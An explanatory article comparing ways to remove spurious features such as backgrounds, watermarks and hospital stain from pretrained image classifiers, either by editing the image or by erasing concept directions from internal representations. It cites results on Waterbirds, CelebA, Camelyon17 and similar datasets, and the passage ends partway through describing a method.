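# Removing spurious features from a pretrained vision model: editing the image or editing the representation

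## Spurious features, and the two places to remove them

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label, which it learns to do from examples that people have already labelled. Suppose a team trains one to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land. When the team gives it a photograph of a gull, a waterbird, in front of a bamboo forest, the classifier returns "landbird", because nearly all the training photographs with forest in the background had that label.

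The team has a trained model with a known fault and would rather not train a new one from scratch. The team can remove the forest from the image before the model processes it, or change the model's computation so that any information the network has extracted about the forest no longer affects the label.

### Where each edit acts

Write *x* for the image, a grid of pixel values. A neural network passes *x* through a series of layers, each of which computes a new vector or grid of numbers from the one before. The numbers at a chosen layer are the representation, *h*. The remaining layers turn *h* into *z*, a list of scores with one entry per label, and the label with the highest score is the model's output. Cutting the network at the chosen layer gives two functions:

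*h* = *f*₁(*x*) and *z* = *f*₂(*h*)

An image edit replaces *x* with a changed image *x*′, which the network processes like any other image. A representation edit keeps *x* and either replaces *h* with a changed *h*′ before the later layers run, or changes the weights that produce or use *h*. For the gull, an image edit might paint out the bamboo, while a representation edit would find the numbers in *h* that carry information about forest and cancel them. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, combine the two kinds of edit using the same notation. They run one classifier on an image and again on a copy without the background, then replace the first run's internal states for the background region with those from the second. They repeat this at every layer because the result depends on which layer they change.

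### What makes a feature spurious

The forest is a spurious feature, which is something in an image that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label true. The bird's shape, which does make the label true, is the core feature here. Spurious features are also called shortcuts, confounders or cues.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a formal definition of spuriousness. Someone marks a subset of the input features as relevant to the task, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that subset is spurious, however strong it is. Spurious features therefore can't be identified from the pixels alone. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the forest would be the core feature and the gull would be spurious. Automatic methods have the same limit. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al.,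 2023) points out that removing a shortcut without prior assumptions is impossible even in theory, so someone has to supply knowledge about the feature before either the image or the representation can be edited.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds really do spend more time near water. Others come only from how people collected the data, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset carries the same photographer's signature. According to Steinmann and colleagues, models learn both kinds for much the same reason. Training provides images and labels but doesn't define a waterbird, so a model can fit the labels using the background, which is often the easier pattern to learn.

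Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use "spurious" more narrowly. They call a feature correlated if it merely appears alongside a class, spurious if the classifier has learned it, and harmful if it can trigger the class on its own. Their example comes from ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, where a bird feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird pictures. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of a feeder without a hummingbird as "hummingbird". Under the broader definition, the feeder is spurious if it predicts the label, and whether a given model uses it has to be tested separately.

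Researchers often call a model that uses a spurious feature a Clever Hans predictor. In early twentieth-century Germany, Wilhelm von Osten exhibited Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to the questioner's small involuntary movements. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

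In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name "Clever Hans" to a classifier that recognised horses in a standard benchmark with excellent test accuracy. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a lower corner, and the classifier relied mainly on that tag. Cutting the tag out significantly weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The team used both image edits to diagnose the fault, not to fix it. A deep network with similarly high accuracy hardly reacted when the tag was removed.

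### Measuring the fault

A group is the set of images that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. An image is aligned if the bird has the usual background for its kind, and conflicting if it has the other one. The table gives invented results for a test set in which 95% of the images of each kind of bird are aligned.

| Group | Background | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
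|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | aligned | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | conflicting | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | aligned | 950 | 912 | 96% |
| Waterbirds on land | conflicting | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Plain average accuracy counts every image alike: 1,908 of 2,000 correct, or 95.4%. Three other measures look at the groups.

- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, here 50%.
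- Average group accuracy is the mean of the group figures, each counting equally: (98 + 80 + 96 + 50) / 4 = 81%.
- The largest gap is the distance between the best and the worst group: 98 − 50 = 48 percentage points.

Plain accuracy looks good because only 100 of the 2,000 images are conflicting. It would still be 92% if the model got all 100 wrong. The largest gap needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a model that is equally bad everywhere has a gap of zero.

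Real models show the same pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird task as a dataset called Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, in the standard way, by minimising average error. On test images, it reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group. This weakness was not visible in the training accuracy, because the network had fitted even the rarest group almost perfectly. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the skewed training data. "Average accuracy" and "average group accuracy" on Waterbirds can therefore differ widely for the same model.

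Held-out data do not help if they have the same skew. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by accuracy on a validation set, which is often a random sample of the data they already have. A repaired version of the invented model might score 96%, 90%, 94% and 90% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Its worst-group accuracy would rise from 50% to 90%, but it would classify 1,895 images correctly instead of 1,908, so a developer who compares only overall accuracy would reject it.

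Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by balancing the backgrounds in their validation set, but they warn that an ordinary project would not have such a set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately kept the skew to imitate medical practice. In the symmetric version of their setup, each conflicting group has 2 of the 200 validation images. Even a developer who knows the groups learns little from their accuracies, because one image changes a group's accuracy by 50 percentage points.

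### The datasets, and where their spurious features sit

Masking or repainting a region of an image requires knowing where the region is. This is easy in the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs along their outlines and pasting them onto oceans and lakes or onto bamboo and broadleaf forest. The boundary between the core feature (the bird) and the spurious feature (the background) is therefore known to the pixel.

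UrbanCars, a dataset introduced by Li and colleagues for telling urban cars such as sedans from country cars such as trucks, has two spurious features in separate parts of the image. Each car stands in the centre, on an urban or country background, with an urban or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to its right. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently, so neither matches in 0.25% of the training images. The combinations of car, background and object make eight groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with standard training reaches 98.5% accuracy on the skewed distribution but 20.0% in the worst group. Accuracy drops by 8.3 points when only the background doesn't match the car and by 10.1 when only the object doesn't. When neither matches, it drops by 61.4 points, far more than the other two drops combined, so a test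 that varies one cue at a time would miss most of the loss in accuracy.

In the CelebA hair-colour task, the model classifies photographs of celebrities as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Gender shows in several parts of a face. Delzer and Bender list beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup among its signs, and hairstyle overlaps with the region the model needs to classify hair colour.

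In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) use CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to predict pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs), with the patient's recorded sex as the spurious feature. They find that the influence of sex is concentrated around the breast shadow and the lower regions outside the lungs, so the feature has a rough location but no clear boundary.

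The spurious features in the last two datasets come from how the images were made. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, and the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread there. The spurious feature is the hospital. Of the two hospitals that Delzer and Bender use, one produces pinkish images and the other purplish ones. This kind of colour cast covers tumour and healthy tissue alike, so there is no patch to paint out. ISIC2019 contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, which the model must sort into melanoma and harmless moles. In the experiments of Achara and colleagues, the spurious feature is the source collection. A separate network could tell the two collections apart with 99% accuracy, but the regions that mattered to its predictions varied from image to image and sometimes lay close to the lesion or over it, so there is no patch to paint out here either.

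Achara and colleagues also measured how much of the problem comes from the skew by training the same networks on skewed and on roughly balanced data. For a ResNet-50, the largest gap fell from 24 points to 3 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 12 on CheXpert. On Camelyon17 it fell only from 40 to 28, so differences between hospitals seem to do harm there even when hospital and label are nearly uncorrelated.

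### Place of the edit and retraining

Whether to edit the image or the representation is a separate choice from whether to train the model further. Either edit can work at test time, on each image, without changing the model's weights, or it can be part of further training.

| | At test time, no retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Image edit | Masking: cover the parts of the image most associated with the spurious feature | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD): add edited copies of training images, made with a generative model, and train on the enlarged set |
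| Representation edit | P-ClArC: project out of *h* a direction that stands for the spurious feature | RR-ClArC: train further with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to such a direction |

The masking example comes from Achara and colleagues, who covered 32 cells of a 16-by-16 grid over each image. Delzer and Bender compared the other three methods on the same faulty models. A fair comparison must keep the columns apart, because if a retrained model with a representation edit beats an untouched model with a masked image, the improvement may come from the retraining rather than the place of the edit.

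A few methods are harder to place in the scheme. Last-layer retraining, which fits only the final layer again on balanced data, belongs at the bottom right because it changes the weights applied to the representation. Wang and Lu propose a repair that falls between the columns. It leaves the classifier's original weights fixed but adds two small modules, one to choose a layer and one to rebuild the representation there, and training them still requires collecting training pairs and running an optimiser.

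### Two meanings of robustness

A model is robust to a changed background if it still labels a gull correctly when the forest behind it is replaced with a lake. Adversarial robustness is accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel within a small fixed budget. The model passes on an image *x* with true label *y* only if *y* keeps the highest score on *x* + *δ* for every perturbation *δ* of size at most *ε*. If some *δ* makes the model fail, *x* + *δ* is called an adversarial example. Delzer and Bender note that such a change is often barely visible, can look like random noise, and gives no information about which concepts the model relies on. A new background is a large, obvious change that leaves the bird intact and can be chosen without using the model.

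A model can resist adversarial perturbations and still rely on spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues looked for spurious features in a ResNet-50 trained to resist such perturbations, and two human labellers agreed on 322 of them in 230 ImageNet classes, including the hummingbird's feeder. Conversely, a model that ignored the forest could still change its output because of faint noise on the gull.

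## The case for editing the image

A network can't use information that it never receives. If the forest behind the gull is no longer in the pixels, no later layer can extract it, whatever the network's design. This is the central argument for editing the image, and it has a precise form. Let *y* be the label, *s* the value of the spurious feature and *x*′ the edited image. Suppose that among images with the same label, *x*′ is statistically independent of *s*, so that nothing in an edited picture of a waterbird depends on whether the original background was land or water. The output of any classifier *f* is then independent of *s* too:

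*P*(*f*(*x*′) = *y* | *y*, *s*) = *P*(*f*(*x*′) = *y* | *y*)

The left side is the accuracy in one group. The right side does not contain *s*, so every model has the same accuracy on waterbirds from land as on waterbirds from water. That accuracy may still be low, and the guarantee holds only if the edit achieves the independence.

The other arguments are practical. A person can check an edited picture by eye without knowing anything about the network. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) rely on this when they ask a human teacher to compare images with their edited versions, which requires knowledge of the subject but no training in data science. Editing also works on a model available only as an online service, and the same edited image can be used with any number of models.

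Editing the image also avoids the need to find where a network stores the feature. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for a linear classifier that takes the output of a large pretrained network as its input. They report Gain, the share of a model's errors that a repair removes. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a square, and the brightness of the background was the spurious feature. Deleting the background direction from the representation and refitting the classifier gave a Gain of 53%, while training on edited images gave 85%. On CelebA hair colour, the figures were 23% and 71%. They attribute the difference to the pretrained network spreading a concept over several directions, so that deleting one leaves others in place. Each figure comes from a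 single run.

### Masking and inpainting

Masking covers part of the image with a fixed fill. Let *m* be a grid that holds 1 for every pixel to keep and 0 for every pixel to hide, and let *c* be an image of one constant colour. *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification* (2026) gives the edited image as

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *x* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *c*

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. With *m* set to 1 on the gull, the bird stays as it was and the forest becomes a flat field of colour. Wang and Lu use the average colour of the training images as a fill, but only in a secondary check, because the result looks less natural than a bird on a real background.

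The mask is the difficult part. Waterbirds comes with outlines of the birds, but most collections have no outlines, so someone has to draw the masks or run a segmenter, a model that marks which pixels belong to an object. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, ran a general-purpose segmenter on photographs of wild jaguars with the one-word prompt "jaguar". They inspected the most fragmented masks and found that the segmenter had usually missed thin parts of the jaguar's body because plants were in front of it. Editing with such a mask hides some of the jaguar along with the forest, which damages the core feature.

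In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small detector instead of using a general segmenter, using coarse patch-by-patch labels on 287 Waterbirds images. They warn that a general segmenter may do badly on industrial or scientific images that look unlike its training data.

Inpainting hides the same pixels, then uses a generative network to predict new ones from the pixels that remain. It suits a separate object, such as the fire hydrant beside a car in UrbanCars. The mask has to be the right size. *Corner Cases* (2025) widens each mask before filling it, to avoid leaving traces at the object's edge. *What Shape Is Optimal for Masks in Text Removal?* (2025) reports that the fill gets considerably worse if the mask is much wider than the object.

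An inpainting network fills a gap with what usually appears there, which can bring the spurious feature back. For example, a generator trained on ordinary photographs might well paint the sea when filling in everything around a gull. The rest of the scene can also still predict the label. In *Corner Cases*, backgrounds still held cues to the original photograph's label after the pipeline had painted out the main object.

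### Pasting the object onto another background

Background replacement needs a mask for the object and a supply of other backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer automate the process for photographs of birds. Their detector separates the bird from its surroundings, and an inpainting network fills the hole it leaves. The program then pastes each bird, slightly resized, moved and rotated, onto a background from another photograph.

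The choice of new background affects what the edit achieves. Wang and Lu mostly replace the background with one of the opposite kind, so the gull from the bamboo forest would go onto water. The water is itself a cue for the right label, so a model that then predicts "waterbird" may be using the water. In a second version, Wang and Lu draw from all backgrounds regardless of the label. This breaks the correlation between background and label across a set of images, though each image still contains a background cue.

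Roder and Schweighofer use their edited images for training. They decided against cutting out the object at test time because the detector would then have to work reliably on every new image, and running it would add computation to each prediction.

### Generating a counterfactual image

Masking and pasting require someone to locate the feature. A generative model can find the pixels to change by itself if it has a classifier that recognises the feature. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, do this with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Their method, FastDiME, takes a pacemaker out of a chest X-ray as follows:

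1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray, 160 steps on a 400-step scale.
2. Estimate the clean image. If *x*ₜ is the noisy image at step *t*, *ε* the diffusion model's estimate of the noise and *a*ₜ the share of the signal left at that step, the estimate is (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) *ε*) / √*a*ₜ.
3. Give this estimate to a classifier for pacemakers, and compute which pixel changes would make "no pacemaker" more likely while keeping the picture close to the original.
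4. Remove one step of noise, shifting the result in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left. In the second half of the process, restore the original pixels wherever the estimate hardly differs from them.

An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete new image each time it needed the pixel changes in step 3, so the computation it needed grew with the square of the number of steps. DiME took 12 hours and 10 minutes to process 1,000 CelebA faces on one graphics card, and FastDiME took 46 minutes. The quality was similar. On a standard measure of realism where lower is better, DiME scored 3.2 and FastDiME 4.2 on the faces, but on chest X-rays DiME scored 73 and FastDiME 61.

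The pacemaker classifier is separate from the diagnostic model under test, so the method doesn't need access to the diagnostic model's internals. Weng and colleagues trained three models to detect an enlarged heart, using data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. They then added or removed the pacemaker in every test image. The predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12 respectively. Relying on pacemakers would have helped the third model little in training, and the changes in its predictions almost cancelled out across images, so much of the 0.12 probably comes from other small changes the edit accidentally made to the images.

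Weng and colleagues acknowledge that a generator can learn the same correlation as the diagnostic model and remove signs of disease along with the pacemaker. To limit this, they trained the pacemaker classifier only on patients with the disease, but some edits still changed more than the intended feature.

Researchers can also use the classifier under test to guide the edit toward a different label. The edit then shows what that classifier responds to. This may be the core feature rather than a spurious one, so a person or a trusted model has to judge each edit before anyone uses it to repair the classifier, as in Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation.

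### Keeping the edit from becoming an adversarial example

Adversarial examples and guided edits both come from following a classifier's gradient, the direction of pixel change that alters its output fastest. Under Weng and colleagues' definition, a counterfactual image must also look realistic and keep the original's content. The diffusion model helps keep the edit realistic because each denoising step suppresses changes that do not fit natural images, including most faint, noise-like patterns.

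*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) argues that keeping the edited image natural-looking isn't enough. Even among natural-looking images, a classifier's output has small local irregularities, and a search for the smallest edit that changes the label tends to find one. The paper's method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly, then follows the copy's gradient instead of the original's. At every step, it also restores pixels that didn't need to change, and it stops a second edit of the same image from repeating the first.

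To check for adversarial edits, the team retrained the classifier from different starting weights and counted how many successful edits also changed the retrained classifier's label. An edit that exploits the quirks of one set of weights should fail this test. On CelebA faces with an added copyright tag, 100% of SCE's successful edits passed, compared with 15% of FastDiME's. On the synthetic squares, removing the diffusion model lowered SCE's pass rate from 96% to 41%. Without the smooth copy, SCE changed the label of only 2% of the images.

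The check can still miss adversarial edits, because a meaningless pattern may fool both the classifier and the copy. In the 2026 comparison by Bender and colleagues, SCE often painted masks and odd textures onto faces, and these edits passed at a high rate. Bender and colleagues therefore give more weight to Gain, since a model would learn nothing useful about real images from a meaningless pattern.

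Their own method, DiDAE, computes no gradients at all. A pretrained network such as CLIP turns the image into a vector *z*, and a dictionary supplies directions that stand for single properties, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves *z* along one direction *v*:

*z*′ = *z* + *δv*

The step *δ* moves that property to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images, so the edit is large enough to see but stays within the range of real images. A diffusion model then turns *z*′ back into a picture, using a second code for whatever *z* doesn't specify, such as pose and layout. DiDAE counts as an image edit because the representation it changes belongs to a separate network, and the classifier under repair receives only the new picture.

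The table gives each method's speed, in images per second on one graphics card, and the Gain after retraining on the images that method edited.

| Method | Squares: speed | Gain | CelebA hair colour: speed | Gain | Camelyon17: speed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 0.03 | 69% | 0.02 | 16% | 0.02 | −4% |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 66% | 1.5 | 13% | 0.43 | 15% |
| SCE | 0.02 | 91% | 0.02 | 23% | 0.02 | 22% |
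| DiDAE | 47.8 | 77% | 14.3 | 36% | 0.35 | 35% |

DiDAE is roughly 2,400 times as fast as SCE on the squares but slightly slower than FastDiME on Camelyon17. Its lead in Gain on Camelyon17 is uncertain, because its result varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE's comes from one run. DiDAE also needs a dictionary and a decoder that suit the images, which someone may have to train.

### A background, a watermark and a stain

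A background is easy to locate, but every photograph has one, so removing a forest means replacing it with a flat colour, a background of the other kind or one picked at random. Generators also sometimes change more than the background. In DiDAE's edits of animal photographs, rocks turned into grass behind an unchanged lizard, as intended. But many of its edits to ImageNet pictures of railway cars, where the spurious feature was a view down the tracks, recomposed the whole scene, and some removed the car.

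A translucent watermark is a clearer case, because there is an original without it. Bender, Delzer and colleagues pasted a copyright tag into the lower right corner of CelebA faces and made its opacity depend on whether the person was smiling. If *b* is the original pixel, *w* the tag's colour and *α* its opacity, the visible pixel is

*p* = (1 − *α*)*b* + *αw*

Anyone who knows the tag's pixel value *w* and opacity *α* can recover the original pixel value *b* from the observed value *p* using *b* = (*p* − *αw*) / (1 − *α*). This works well for a faint tag, but at an opacity of 0.9 it multiplies any error in *p* by ten, and under a fully opaque tag *b* cannot be recovered from *p*.

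Recovering the face isn't necessary, though. The tag is informative only because its opacity varies with the label, so printing it at the same opacity on every photograph would remove the information as effectively as deleting it. Covering the same corner of every photograph with a grey box would also work. If the box covered only the visible tags, it would mark the same photographs they did, and the information would remain.

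If nobody knows about the tag in advance, a generator has to find it. Bender and colleagues ran this test with a ResNet-18. Retraining on SCE's edits removed 70% of the model's errors, compared with 8% for retraining on FastDiME's.

The hardest case is the difference between hospitals in Camelyon17, which comes from tissue staining and the scanner. There is no separate patch to mask, so SCE's method of restoring the pixels outside the edited region does not help. DiDAE can shift the whole image along a direction, but every slide is stained and scanned, so there is no neutral appearance to shift it to. The editor can convert all slides to the look of one hospital, or give each slide a randomly chosen look. Converting only the purplish slides is risky, because any trace of the conversion will identify the hospital they came from.

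For this kind of feature, "remove it from the image" is not a definite operation, so the useful goal is the independence in the formula above. Among slides with the same diagnosis, the edited image should not depend on the hospital. Looking at the slides can't establish this, because two sets may look equally pink to a pathologist while a network can still distinguish them by fine texture. A stricter check is to train a new network to predict the hospital from the edited slides, separately for tumour and healthy tissue, and see whether it beats chance.

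### Blank patches and outlines

The main objection to editing the image is that a blank patch adds something new to the picture, often something the network has never seen. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier labels a photograph with randomly blanked squares "crossword puzzle". The colour of the fill can also mislead the classifier. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that classifiers often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse when the fill was black.

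*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that found a brain tumour on a complete scan but returned "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors were consistently skewed towards "healthy". So when masking a spurious feature at test time changes a model's predictions, we can't tell whether the cause is the loss of the feature or the mask itself.

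Changing what fills the hidden region helps only partly. Sridhar and colleagues got inconsistent results when they used the average colour instead of black. Blurring the region reduces the shift in a ResNet's predictions, but *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that it lets information through, since a person can roughly guess the label of a completely blurred photograph.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They fit a linear layer on the model's output scores so that the prediction for a masked image matches the prediction for the full one. This reduced the bias about as well as retraining on masked images did, and often better. However, they designed it for explaining models. When the goal is to remove a spurious feature, matching the full-image prediction would partly undo the edit, because that prediction relies on the forest.

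A patch can also reveal what it covers. Greying out the cow next to a car in UrbanCars leaves a cow-shaped patch. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) measured how much a mask can reveal, using masks that mark the pixels most important for the label. The masks alone were enough for almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues found the same problem in pretrained models that match photographs of individual jaguars. They hid the jaguar and tested how well each model could still match the animals, so a good score had to come from the rest of the image. They report this score as a fraction of the score for the jaguar alone. When they blacked out the animal along its outline, the fraction averaged 0.50 across 102 models, and 12 models did at least as well without the jaguar as with it. When they instead filled the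 gap with generated jungle (inpainting), the average fell to 0.40 and only 3 models did as well without the jaguar. Two models scored slightly higher after inpainting. The remaining 0.40 does not measure leakage alone, because the real surroundings also help to identify an animal.

In reply, defenders of image edits recommend inpainting for a model that nobody will retrain and training on edited images for a model that can be trained further. The jaguar results support inpainting as an improvement but not a complete fix. Training on many grey patches adapts a network to grey, but *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* found that such a network could still recognise sunglasses from the shape of the patch that hid them.

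Random pairing solves this problem. Roder and Schweighofer trained classifiers on Waterbirds after deleting every image in which bird and background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy was 33% with standard training, 79% with the best competing method, and 92% with background swapping. The quality of the fill made little difference, and even a constant colour or scrambled pixels worked well. These fills leave a bird-shaped hole in the background, but the hole has the outline of a different bird, chosen without regard to the label, so it is useless as a cue. A fixed model that receives one edited image at a time lacks this protection because it has not learned to ignore the hole.

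## The case for erasing a direction from the representation

A spurious feature with no outline, such as the stain in Camelyon17, may be easier to remove from the network's representation than from the image. A layer turns every image into the same number of values, and a feature spread across the whole image can still shift those values in a consistent direction. If it does, one linear operation can cancel the shift, whichever pixels caused it.

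Erasing a direction requires no mask or generative model. It works the same way on every image and takes only a few thousand multiplications for a layer of 2,048 values. Concept erasure means changing a representation so that a given kind of classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from it, and there is a formula that provably achieves this for linear classifiers. The team needs access to the network's internals and a set of images labelled for the spurious feature.

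### Projecting out a concept activation vector

To find a direction for the forest, the team collects some images with forest behind the bird and some without, and runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. It then fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets of representations. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, *v*. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use it in Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), which replaces the representation *h* with

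*h*′ = *h* − *vv*ᵀ(*h* − *z*)

Here *z* is a reference point among the representations, not the list of scores. The number *v*ᵀ(*h* − *z*) measures how far *h* lies from *z* along *v*, and the formula subtracts that multiple of *v* from *h*. Every image's representation ends up at the same position along *v*, and its components at right angles to *v* don't change.

Suppose the representation has two values. The first describes the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and the second describes the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The gull in front of the bamboo forest then has *h* = (1, −1). The final layer has weights (1, 2), so it relies on the background twice as much as on the bird. A positive score means "waterbird". Let *z* = 0.

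- Without an edit, the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, which is wrong.
- With *v* = (0, 1), *v*ᵀ*h* = −1, so *h*′ = (1, 0). The score is +1, which is right.
- With a tilted *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *v*ᵀ*h* = −0.2, so *h*′ = (1.12, −0.84). The score is −0.56, which is still wrong.

Erasing the tilted direction leaves most of the background in place and changes the core feature from 1 to 1.12. The effect on the other groups is worse.

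| Image | *h* | Score, no edit | Score, *v* = (0, 1) | Score, *v* = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | −1 (wrong) | +1 | −0.56 (wrong) |
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | +3 | +1 | −0.08 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 1) | +1 (wrong) | −1 | +0.56 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | +0.08 (wrong) |

The reason lies in the weights. Anders and colleagues show that projecting *h* just before a linear layer is equivalent to changing that layer's weights from *w* to *w* − (*w*ᵀ*v*)*v* and adjusting its constant term. The repaired model therefore runs as fast as the original. But with the tilted *v*, the new weights are (−0.32, 0.24), so looking like a waterbird now counts against the label "waterbird".

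The result also depends on the reference point *z*. Anders and colleagues usually set it to the average representation of images without the unwanted feature. This works for a watermark because the edit leaves clean images almost unchanged, provided that the network encodes every other concept at right angles to *v*, which they call a strong assumption. But a background has no "clean" state. If *z* is the average of the land images, (0, −1), the edit sets every bird's background to land, and both groups of waterbirds score −1. Setting *z* midway between land and water avoids this.

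### A guarantee against every linear classifier

P-ClArC removes the direction that one classifier found, but another classifier may find the same concept along a different direction. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) rules this out for all linear classifiers. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. "Better" means a lower loss, whether cross-entropy (the usual training loss) or any other convex loss.

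One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over the land images is at least as high as the loss at their average score, and the same holds for the water images. A linear classifier's average score depends only on the average representation, so if land and water images have the same average representation, they also have the same average score. The classifier then can't have a lower average loss than one that gives every image that score. The two average representations are equal exactly when every value in the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

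Many edits satisfy this condition, including one that sets the whole representation to zero. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the affine edit that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change:

*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average representation of all images. The matrix *W* rescales the representation so that it varies equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result from *h*.

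For a concept with two values, such as land and water, LEACE reduces to a form that is easier to compare with P-ClArC. Let *d* be the difference between the two average representations and *Σ* the covariance matrix of the representation, assumed invertible. Then

*h*′ = *h* − *d* · [*d*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)] / [*d*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*d*]

LEACE moves each image's representation along *d*, the line between the two averages, but uses another direction, *Σ*⁻¹*d*, to determine how far. P-ClArC uses a single direction, *v*, for both. LEACE also needs no fitted classifier, only averages and covariances.

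A nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept after LEACE. For example, one value in the representation might be 0 for every water image, and +1 or −1 equally often for land images. Its average is 0 for both groups, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but squaring it separates land from water perfectly.

How much the remaining nonlinear information matters depends on the layer. Only a linear layer follows the last representation, and Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) point out in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* that such a layer can't use nonlinear information in a two-class task. After an earlier layer, the rest of the network is a nonlinear classifier and may still use it. Belrose and colleagues address this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, which they tested on language models.

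### How much a nonlinear classifier recovers

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar measured this leakage on CelebA in *MANCE* (July 2026). They took 768-value image representations from CLIP ViT-B/32, a pretrained network, and erased each of the dataset's 40 labelled attributes in turn, using 1,200 training and 300 test images. After each erasure, they trained a new two-layer network to predict the erased attribute. Leakage is this network's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common value, in percentage points.

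They also checked whether erasing an attribute damaged five others, using the five least correlated with it in one set of tests and the five most correlated in the other. For the attribute "male", the most correlated include lipstick, heavy makeup and the absence of a beard. A method covers an attribute if it can erase that attribute without lowering average accuracy on the other five by more than a chosen limit. The table uses a limit of 3 points.

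| Method | Least correlated: leakage | Covered (of 40) | At chance | Most correlated: leakage | Covered (of 40) | At chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 6.4 | 40 | 16 | 6.2 | 37 | 16 |
| INLP | 5.5 | 40 | 26 | 5.6 | 40 | 26 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | 29 | 29 | 0.0 | 15 | 15 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 40 | 39 | 2.6 | 34 | 28 |

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier for the concept, projects out its direction and repeats. Obliviator is an earlier nonlinear method, and its zeros cover only the attributes it could erase within the budget. LEACE left about 6 points on average, but the amount varied widely between attributes. It left 15.3 points for "attractive" but none for "bald", which is so rare that a classifier can hardly do better than always guessing "not bald".

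MANCE++, the strongest version of the method that Avitan and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE, then remove the two directions in which the variance differs most between images with and without the attribute.
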